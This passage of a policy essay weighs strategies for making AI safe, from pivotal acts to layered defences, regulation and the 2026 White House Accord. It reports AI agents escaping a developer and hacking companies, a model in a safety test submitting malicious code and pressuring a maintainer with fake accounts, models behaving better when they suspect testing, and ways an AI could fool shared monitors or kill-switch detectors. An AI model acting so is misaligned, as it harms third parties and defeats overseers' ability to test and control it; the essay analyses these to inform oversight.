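The early nuclear arms race gives this fear some support, since the American lead alarmed Stalin even without an announced plan to disarm him by force.

Critch also finds a gap in the argument for a pivotal act. Even if somebody will eventually build a deadly AI unless the world prevents it, the first company to build a safe one need not stop the others alone. Before building it, the company will probably develop AI capabilities that surprise outsiders. It could demonstrate these capabilities to officials who had not taken the danger seriously, and those officials could then regulate the whole industry.

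*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, by Critch, distinguishes pivotal acts from pivotal processes. His example of an outcome that either could achieve is a much more secure internet combined with devices around the world that can disable computers running rogue AI with an electromagnetic pulse. It would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed this system on everybody, and a pivotal process if several governments and companies each designed, built or installed part of it. Critch grants that involving more people makes coordination harder, but he still considers the process safer and more practical because it can happen piece by piece and doesn't make one group look like a threat to everyone else.

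Yudkowsky replied that the example sounded less frightening than destroying GPUs only because it was vague. Somebody would still have to monitor the world's computers and decide what to do about countries that refused. That criticism is fair, because dividing a coercive system among many institutions does not make it voluntary. Another commenter wrote that people favour pivotal acts because they do not expect governments to listen, so telling them that the job belongs to the United Nations is no use.

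Rob Bensinger, then at MIRI, distinguished two meanings of "safer", since a cautious project may be less likely to cause a disaster itself but leave the world more exposed to one caused by somebody else. He compared this with the FDA's decision to keep Covid tests off the market early in the pandemic, which prevented harm from bad tests but, in his view, led to much more harm from the disease. He welcomed the idea of pivotal processes but wanted people to keep discussing pivotal acts, because a developer that turned out to need one might otherwise have to improvise. He also suggested a less destructive pivotal act, in which an AI would help scientists build fast simulations of the best human thinkers, who could monitor AI projects and intervene only where necessary.

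Another of Critch's readers pointed out a trade-off between technical and political ability. A group with a powerful enough AI could act without allies, while if all governments agreed to stop, they would need no AI. Most realistic plans fall between these extremes. With more political support, a plan can rely on a less powerful AI, which is easier to test and control.

### Steering without a major event

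Jan Kulveit, who compared making AI safe with making a nuclear power plant safe, doubts that success requires any single large event. As AI grows more powerful, developers may find that systems which reliably do what people want also perform better, giving them a commercial incentive to build such systems. Customers, professional norms and better theory could also encourage this. He does not think the commercial incentive is enough alone, but believes that together these influences could become enough, without any event that people recognise as important at the time. He puts the chance that a planned pivotal act will be the solution at about 2 to 5 per cent.

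Kulveit thinks people overlook the possibility of a process that persuades 20 per cent of AI developers a year to take safety seriously. If a fifth of the remaining sceptics changed their minds each year, about two-thirds would have done so after five years. How much this helps depends on how the harm arises. When many producers each add a little pollution, as with CFCs, persuading two-thirds of them removes much of the harm, but if one careless developer can kill everyone, the remaining third may still do so.

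Kulveit challenged readers to name a pivotal act from the past three billion years. The history of medicines, cars, CFCs and nuclear weapons supports his scepticism about such acts, since no single act removed any of those hazards. It gives less support to the idea that safety can arrive unnoticed, because Gorbachev's concessions and the Montreal Protocol changed a great deal and people could see at the time that they were important. Bensinger considers advanced AI an exception to such patterns, so for him the lack of a past example proves little.

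### Safety in layers

Jason Crawford, who writes The Roots of Progress, expects people to make AI safe gradually by combining many products, techniques and norms, as they did with fire. He criticises people in AI safety who dismiss any proposal that would not withstand the most powerful AI imaginable, and argues that they should embrace "every idea that can provide any increment of security".

It can be hard to tell which safety ideas help. Crawford's list of road safety measures includes antilock brakes, which did little to make Munich's taxis safer. Crawford grants that weaknesses may stay hidden until a disaster exposes them, and that an AI disaster could be too large to learn from. His history of fire cannot show whether people could learn from a disaster that large, because the cities survived their fires.

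Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more detailed case in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for productivity, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to be just as slow to trust AI with dangerous jobs. For example, a robot that stole paper clips because its owner had asked for them quickly would never be put in charge of anything important.

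Narayanan and Kapoor want most of the protection to lie outside the AI model. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a salesman or a fraudster, so email filters and secure browsers are a better defence than training the model to refuse. They call their general strategy resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong.

They reject nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI. Many organisations already know how to train capable models, and the cost keeps falling, so governments would need increasingly harsh measures to enforce the limits. Concentrating AI in a few companies would also create single points of failure. If thousands of businesses relied on one model, a weakness in it could expose them all to attack, as weaknesses in Microsoft Windows exposed its users to computer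 worms in the 2000s.

Some of the essay's evidence is out of date. It describes unreliability as a major barrier to useful AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). But Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, note that by the end of 2025 agents were automating software tasks that take hours. The essay also predicts that the risks will come mainly from using AI rather than developing it. But in 2026, according to the same post, agents broke loose inside OpenAI, reached the internet and hacked other companies. Even if hospitals and factories adopt AI slowly, this will not protect anyone from a system that escapes from its developer.

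The essay's nuclear comparison has a similar limit. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is because power station accidents mostly harm people nearby. Governments therefore have good reason to prevent local AI accidents, but less reason to prevent those that would mostly harm other countries.

### What if the layers fail together?

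Defence in depth works well only if the layers have different weaknesses. Suppose that a company has five protections against dangerous behaviour by its AI, and each misses 20 per cent of dangerous failures. If they miss failures independently, the share that gets past all five is

$$0.2^5 = 0.00032$$

or about 0.03 per cent. If all five miss the same failures, 20 per cent get through, and the company might as well have only one protection.

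Even a small overlap in the layers' weaknesses can let many more failures through. Suppose that 1 failure in 100 defeats all five layers, and that the layers otherwise work independently, with each still missing 20 per cent of failures overall. About 1.03 per cent of failures then get through, more than thirty times as many as with full independence. A sixth layer with the same weakness would reduce this only to about 1.00 per cent.

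If the company tested its protections separately, it would find that each missed 20 per cent of dangerous failures, but not whether they tended to miss the same ones. If they did, multiplying the results would give the company false confidence. Even if all five layers were fully independent and its AI produced 1,000 dangerous failures a year, there would be about a 27 per cent chance that at least one got past them all.

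A capable AI, unlike a fire, might look for a weakness that several protections share. In the discussion of Critch's pulse devices, one commenter suggested that an AI could hack the detectors so that no alarm sounded, or send false signals that the devices had fired. Thousands of devices would be no better than one if they all relied on the same detectors. Another commenter replied that engineers can build simple systems that are almost impossible to hack, for instance with software that nobody can alter and three separate computers that check one another. That might work for a switch that cuts the power, but deciding when to use the switch is much more complicated, and the software for it would need regular updates.

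Narayanan and Kapoor believe that defenders also have advantages, because they can examine the inside of a model and because better AI will help them detect deception as well as making deception easier. These advantages are a good reason to use very different kinds of protection. They would be less reassuring if a company used copies of one model to watch another, since all the copies could share the same weakness.

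### What each strategy assumes

| Strategy | Who acts | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Pivotal act | One AI developer | Its AI is powerful enough to stop every rival and does what the developer intends; nobody can stop the rivals by other means |
| Enforced halt | The main governments | Leaders recognise the danger in time; inspectors can find the chips |
| Pivotal process | Many governments and companies | They can agree on a large change and each carry out a part |
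| Gradual steering | Developers, customers and researchers | Small changes add up; a few careless developers cannot undo them |
| Layers and resilience | Regulators, companies and users | People survive early failures; the protections do not all fail together |

AI could advance quickly in two ways. If its abilities jump, protections that worked on one generation of models may all fail on the next. If its abilities grow fast but smoothly, smaller failures can still give some warning, though people will have less time to respond. Bensinger expects a jump because human brains did not evolve special equipment for physics or chemistry, yet an ability to understand everyday surroundings turned out to work for every science, and an AI might acquire something equally general. Kulveit suspects that such arguments rest largely on intuitions about systems that nobody has built. Jurkovic's case for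 a pause requires only fast progress, so it could be right even if abilities never jump.

The two sides also disagree about what early success proves. Narayanan and Kapoor think a system will earn trust by behaving well in minor jobs before anyone gives it important ones. Yudkowsky considers this weak evidence, because a deceptive system would behave well until it was powerful enough to do otherwise. Past technologies such as drugs and cars offer little help with this question, since they could not deliberately deceive the people testing them.

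Some measures would be useful whichever side is right. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to report incidents, and neither would hinder a halt. The two sides conflict more over models that anyone can download and modify. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour releasing such models because this spreads power and gives defenders better tools, but they acknowledge that it could make a superintelligence harder to control. Governments could not try openness first and reverse it later, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

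## Do the historical conditions hold for AI?

The measures that made earlier technologies safer worked under conditions that may not hold for AI. Six of these recur in the history of medicines, cars, CFCs and nuclear weapons, but each was missing in at least one case.

| Condition | Where it helped | Where it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| People can see the harm and survive it | City fires | Leaded petrol, which harmed children invisibly |
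| The warning comes well before the remedy has to work | CFCs, with 13 years from warning to treaty | Thalidomide in West Germany |
| There are few producers | CFCs | Drunk driving, with millions of people to persuade |
| Outsiders can check compliance | Missile inspections under the INF Treaty | Merrell's "clinical trials" of thalidomide |
| Substitutes are affordable | CFC-free sprays | Methyl bromide |
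| Governments can tighten the rules later | The Montreal Protocol | New START, which expired |

In late 2026, only a few companies build the most advanced AI, which should make it easier to control. The other conditions hold only partly or hardly at all. Lack of time is probably the most serious problem, because people need time to invent substitutes, train inspectors and tighten rules.

### What can an analogy show?

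*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Critics of the comparison point out that a nuclear weapon is one kind of military device, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI software is also hard to detect, private companies do much of the research, and experts disagree about the risks.

Hatz accepts these differences but argues that a comparison can be useful without a close resemblance. It helps to know if a policy that worked for nuclear weapons would clearly fail for AI. Nuclear history also provides concepts for describing rivalry between states, and it shows that governments have seriously discussed proposals that would normally sound absurd, such as giving an international body control of the world's uranium.

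That last use needs some care, since those talks failed. Hatz also left out works that discuss the comparison without making recommendations for AI, so the 43 probably overrepresent people who find it helpful.

In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer concludes that the best model depends on what AI becomes. If it is dangerous, expensive to build and reliant on equipment that inspectors can monitor, an international system like the one for nuclear technology may suit it. If it poses little risk, the looser arrangements that govern the internet may be enough. If it is dangerous but easy to obtain, genetic engineering is a closer match. Vermeer advises caution about copying how governments handled encryption.

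One AI model could fit several of these descriptions at different stages. Training it may take a huge data centre, but the finished model can be copied onto a storage drive. Inspectors like those for nuclear plants might therefore control who trains the model but not who uses it after a theft. This is a good reason to examine the conditions separately instead of looking for the technology that AI most resembles.

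### Failures that people could learn from

AI systems failed in 2026 in ways that people noticed and could study, most conspicuously when OpenAI's agents hacked other companies. In September, the White House and six technology companies agreed to a set of safety promises called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a response to the "most alarming run of AI safety failures yet". Politicians reacted to alarming events without waiting for a mass disaster, as they did with thalidomide in the United States.

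Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's executives dismissed internal warnings months before the hacking began. Sagan found the same weakness in American nuclear forces, whose commanders often heard about near accidents but did not learn from them.

One failure happened in July 2026 during a safety test of Claude Mythos 5, a model made by the American company Anthropic. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran the test with internet access and without the model's usual safeguards against hacking. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute said no harm resulted.

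The institute then replayed the scenario and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often, but when researchers asked it separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful. A model's answers about right and wrong are therefore poor evidence of what it will do.

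Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They may have become safer, or they may behave better when they suspect a test, in which case researchers would see fewer failures while the danger stayed the same. Road deaths never had this problem, because counting crashes does not change how often they happen.

Small failures also do not show that people would survive a large one. According to Basu, Anthropic warns in its prospectus for investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

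### How much time does a warning give?

The 13 years between the warning about CFCs and the treaty still left time to prevent most of the possible damage. AI is unlikely to leave that much time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best public evidence on how fast one leading company is moving. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's main finding, that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. The models made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

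The estimate is rough. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the researchers analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. It also covers only well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and progress on messier work may be slower.

Even so, the numbers matter for anyone planning a treaty. The treaties on CFCs and on missiles in Europe each took more than two years after the events that prompted them. During two years of talks, AI would make 2.2 years' worth of progress at 1.1 times the earlier pace, four years' worth at twice that pace, and 5.8 years' worth at 2.9 times.

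The pace may not stay constant either. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the process from continuing. If it does continue, better models could speed up the work on their own successors. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calls this extrapolation naive. Still, even a one-in-ten chance that it is roughly correct would be a strong reason to finish the most important work early.

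The European Union has meanwhile postponed the extra duties that its AI Act places on systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that employers use to choose staff. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the start of these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review. For the first group, this is 16 months later than planned. The delay has less effect on the risk of a model escaping from its developer, because the duties mostly concern how organisations use AI. But it shows that lawmakers can postpone rules by more than a year even while the technology is speeding up.

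The philosopher Toby Ord, in a study that Hatz reviews, argues against people who hope to do most of the safety research just before AI becomes dangerous, when they will know what the dangerous systems look like. He points to Los Alamos, where Soviet spies stole key ideas despite extraordinary security. If AI companies leak at a similar rate, their rivals will stay close behind, and the leader will have little time to pause for safety work.

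### Few leaders and many followers

The companies that signed the Accord are few enough to sit at one table in the White House, and in this respect AI resembles CFCs more than road safety. But Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, nor did any Chinese developer, and a small number of producers is less reassuring when they are racing each other. Hatz describes a model of technology races by Eoghan Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous.

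Controlling the leaders provides less safety the more harm a follower can do. A small factory making CFC-11 illegally in China slightly slowed the recovery of the ozone layer. A small group with a stolen or copied AI model might do as much harm as the company that trained it.

Vermeer finds that effective controls have mostly targeted physical things, because ideas and software are far harder to govern. For AI, the obvious physical target is the supply of advanced chips. Cullen O'Keefe's proposal "Chips for Peace" would have countries regulate their own leading developers, share the benefits of AI widely, and withhold chips and other essentials from states that stay out. The Montreal Protocol used similar pressure and rewards when it restricted trade with non-members and paid poorer members to switch from ozone-depleting chemicals.

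The comparison is encouraging, but the Montreal Protocol did not require any great power to accept permanent inferiority. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, argue that the Soviet Union rejected the 1946 plan for atomic energy because it would have preserved American dominance. They think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. China has little reason to accept chip limits that leave American companies ahead, unless its leaders come to fear AI more than they fear losing the race.

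### Who can check what developers do?

In 1960 a reviewer at the FDA could keep a drug off the American market by writing that its application was incomplete. METR has no power to delay the release of an AI model. Anthropic invited METR to do its assessment, chose what to show it, and had the right to remove non-public information from the published version. It used this right to redact most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the details could speed up other developers. That reason is plausible, but it would justify withholding almost any important fact about a fast-moving company.

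METR had secured one useful protection, the right to say that redactions had been made and whether its conclusions depended on them. It also found things that readers of Anthropic's own documents would have missed. Chan and Huamani report that METR concluded the company's public risk report of August understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

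Anthropic wrote that threshold itself. Cotra explains that the company crosses it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is a plausible cause. In a filing early in November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this standard. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the standard, based on what it expected from future models. Anthropic had already come close to admitting this in the first filing, so METR's publication may have changed little. But METR's researchers had been studying the company since August, and their presence may have influenced both filings.

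Government checks are harder to judge because some of them are secret. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets companies volunteer their most advanced systems for review by federal officials. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked him in September to publish the rules for these reviews. Unless the rules are public, nobody outside the government can tell whether a company that passes has met a demanding standard.

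The ozone treaty had a great advantage because scientists could detect cheating by measuring CFC-11 in the air. Satellite images can show where a large data centre is, but not whether its computers are running a chatbot or designing the next model.

### Is there a substitute for more powerful AI?

DuPont could afford to give up CFCs because they were a small part of its business, whereas advanced AI is nearly all of Anthropic's business. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to being worth more than $2 trillion. A company in this position has far more to lose from a strict rule than DuPont had in 1987.

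Many customers could manage with the models they already have. A firm that uses AI to answer letters or check invoices does not need a system that can design its own successor. If governments stopped only the training of more capable models, existing models would be an affordable substitute for new ones in much of what people use AI for today. But governments and companies are racing to gain a military advantage or beat a rival, and existing models would not be a substitute for those purposes.

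Safer designs that work equally well would be another kind of substitute. Drivers lost nothing when carmakers fitted steering columns that collapsed in a crash, and AI developers would probably welcome a method that made models more controllable at little cost. However, investment in safety can increase the overall danger by encouraging companies to release less mature systems sooner, a risk that Hatz notes and that Stafford and colleagues found in their model. Peltzman similarly worried that drivers with more protection would take more risks. The evidence from seat belts mostly contradicted him, but it may not apply to companies racing to build AI, which know exactly what protection they have bought, while drivers often do not.

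### Is the White House Accord a first step?

The Accord, a one-page document dated 29 September 2026, calls for internal monitoring, internal controls, outside auditors or evaluators, and oversight by an independent committee of each company's board. It set no dates, but on 3 December the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives those dates.

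| By the end of | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up its own model safety team, engage an outside auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls |
| January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls, and try to have an independent board committee check compliance |

The promises are still voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the Accord does not define who may act as an auditor or what independence means. A company could hire a firm to judge controls the firm had helped design, or ask it to examine only the safest part of the business. Desai's own company sells such audits and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the Accord does leave these terms undefined.

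Some evidence supports the view that the Accord is a modest first step. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it and called it "a start". The Accord mentions possible future laws, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding. The companies went from promises without dates to promises with dates in nine weeks. Britain's voluntary reviews of new medicines are a precedent, since compulsory licensing followed within four years.

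On the other reading, the Accord displaces law by making it look unnecessary. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu takes this to mean that Sacks considered the job done. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The precedent for this reading is leaded petrol, which went decades without a ban after a voluntary halt to sales in 1925.

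As it stood in early December, the Accord looked more like a voluntary code than the first stage of a ratchet. The Montreal Protocol was binding from the start, whereas a company that ignores the Accord loses only some goodwill. The Accord's main value may be practical, because if the companies keep their word, by February six of them will have safety teams, auditors and written standards that a later law could build on.

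Governments can weaken or cancel even binding rules, as happened with the nuclear treaties. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reports that Trump, on his first day back in office, cancelled a 2023 order by President Biden under which AI developers had to tell officials how their models had done in safety tests. A president can withdraw an order without the vote in Congress that repealing a law requires. The European Union loosened and tightened its law in the same amendment, which postponed duties on high-risk systems and, from December 2026, banned apps that create fake nude images of real people. Few large companies depended on those apps, so the ban was probably the easier part to agree on.

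Several events in the next year would help show which reading is right. The Accord would look more like a first step if auditors published unfavourable findings, if the companies made their minimum standards public, or if the government refused to buy AI from a company that failed its audit. It would look more like a displacement if companies cited it as a reason to oppose a bill.

### What is preparation worth?

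Nobody knows whether a policy window for a strong law on AI will open, so preparing for one is a gamble. Suppose a window has a 30 per cent chance of opening, and a good law would then have a 10 per cent chance of passing without preparation and a 40 per cent chance with it. Preparation would raise the overall chance of a good law from 3 per cent to 12 per cent.

This assumes that the work is ready in time. If $w$ is the chance of a window, $r$ the chance that the work is ready when it opens, and $p_0$ and $p_1$ the chances of success without and with preparation, then

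$$\text{gain}=w\times r\times(p_1-p_0)$$

If the window opens before the work is ready, $r$ is zero and the gain disappears, however good the proposal would have been.

Groups can respond by preparing a rough proposal first. Suppose a thorough proposal takes 18 months, while a rough one takes six but raises the chance of success to only 25 per cent. The next table compares a window that could open at any time in the next three years with one that could open only in the next 12 months. Each has a 30 per cent chance of opening overall.

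| Plan | Gain if the window may open within three years | Gain if it must open within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough proposal, ready today | 9 points | 9 points |
| Thorough proposal, ready after 18 months | 4.5 points | 0 |
| Rough proposal, ready after 6 months | 3.75 points | 2.25 points |
| Rough after 6 months, thorough after 18 | 6 points | 2.25 points |

If three years are available, the thorough proposal is better than the rough one, and doing both is better still. The combined plan still gains about 5.6 points if writing the rough proposal delays the thorough one by three months. If only a year is available, the thorough proposal is useless unless someone has already started it. People who take METR's findings seriously should therefore have something usable within months, even if they keep improving it afterwards.

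The numbers are invented, and real preparation may raise the chance of success less than fourfold. Other groups may also be preparing. If their drafts already give a good law a 30 per cent chance once the window opens, one more group that raises this to 40 per cent adds only 3 points to the overall chance of a good law. But some work also helps to open the window. If a campaign raises the chance of a window from 30 to 40 per cent and has a thorough proposal ready, the overall chance of a good law rises from 3 to 16 per cent, a gain of 13 points.

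### Implications for different kinds of work

Evaluators should secure the right to publish before they start, while the company still wants their evaluation. METR's right to disclose redactions was more useful than a promise of openness would have been, because readers could see how much evidence was missing. Desai recommends that auditors also state what they examined, what they left out and their business links with the company. Evaluators could also compare a company's summaries with its raw logs, much as Kelsey's inspectors checked the records of drug trials. After the British incident, they also need ways to tell whether a model behaves well because of signs that it is being tested.

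The Accord gives technical researchers an unusually specific opportunity to influence companies' standards. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the new controls must "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The companies have to write minimum standards for this by the end of January, and they will probably copy whatever already exists, as the first car regulators copied a government purchasing list. A working method with clear instructions could enter several companies' standards within weeks, while a better method that arrives in 2028 may have to wait until those standards are revised.

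Researchers who want rivals to share safety methods should keep those methods simple. Hatz summarises Jeffrey Ding's research on how the United States helped other countries secure their nuclear weapons. Simple techniques were easier to pass on, while complex ones needed close cooperation and considerable trust because each side risked exposing secrets. For example, an American AI company could publish a short test for dangerous behaviour, and a Chinese company could run it without revealing anything about its own models.

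Campaigners don't need to wait for a disaster, and should not count on one to produce the right law. They should draft bills now that address failures people have already seen, so that legislators can connect the remedy with the cause. They can also ask for small additions to the Accord, such as a date for finishing audits and a definition of independence. These requests are easy to grant, so a refusal would be good evidence that the signatories do not intend the Accord to become stricter. But a campaign that spends its effort on improving a voluntary code may have no bill ready when Congress is willing to vote.

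Officials can use the government's buying power, as they did with cars before 1966. Agencies could require an independent audit from any company that sells them advanced AI. When officials write rules, they could schedule the later, stricter stages in advance, so that those stages take effect unless someone decides to delay them. The European postponement shows that this protection is only partial, because legislators can change the dates.

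Funders should ask when a project will produce something people can use, as well as how good the final result will be and who else would do the work. Many companies will pay for audits now that the Accord calls for them, so a donor adds little by paying for another. Independent evaluation is a better use of donations. Chan and Huamani report that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. An auditor paid by the companies it examines has a reason to be lenient, and a donor can remove that reason for a small fraction of what the companies spend on training.
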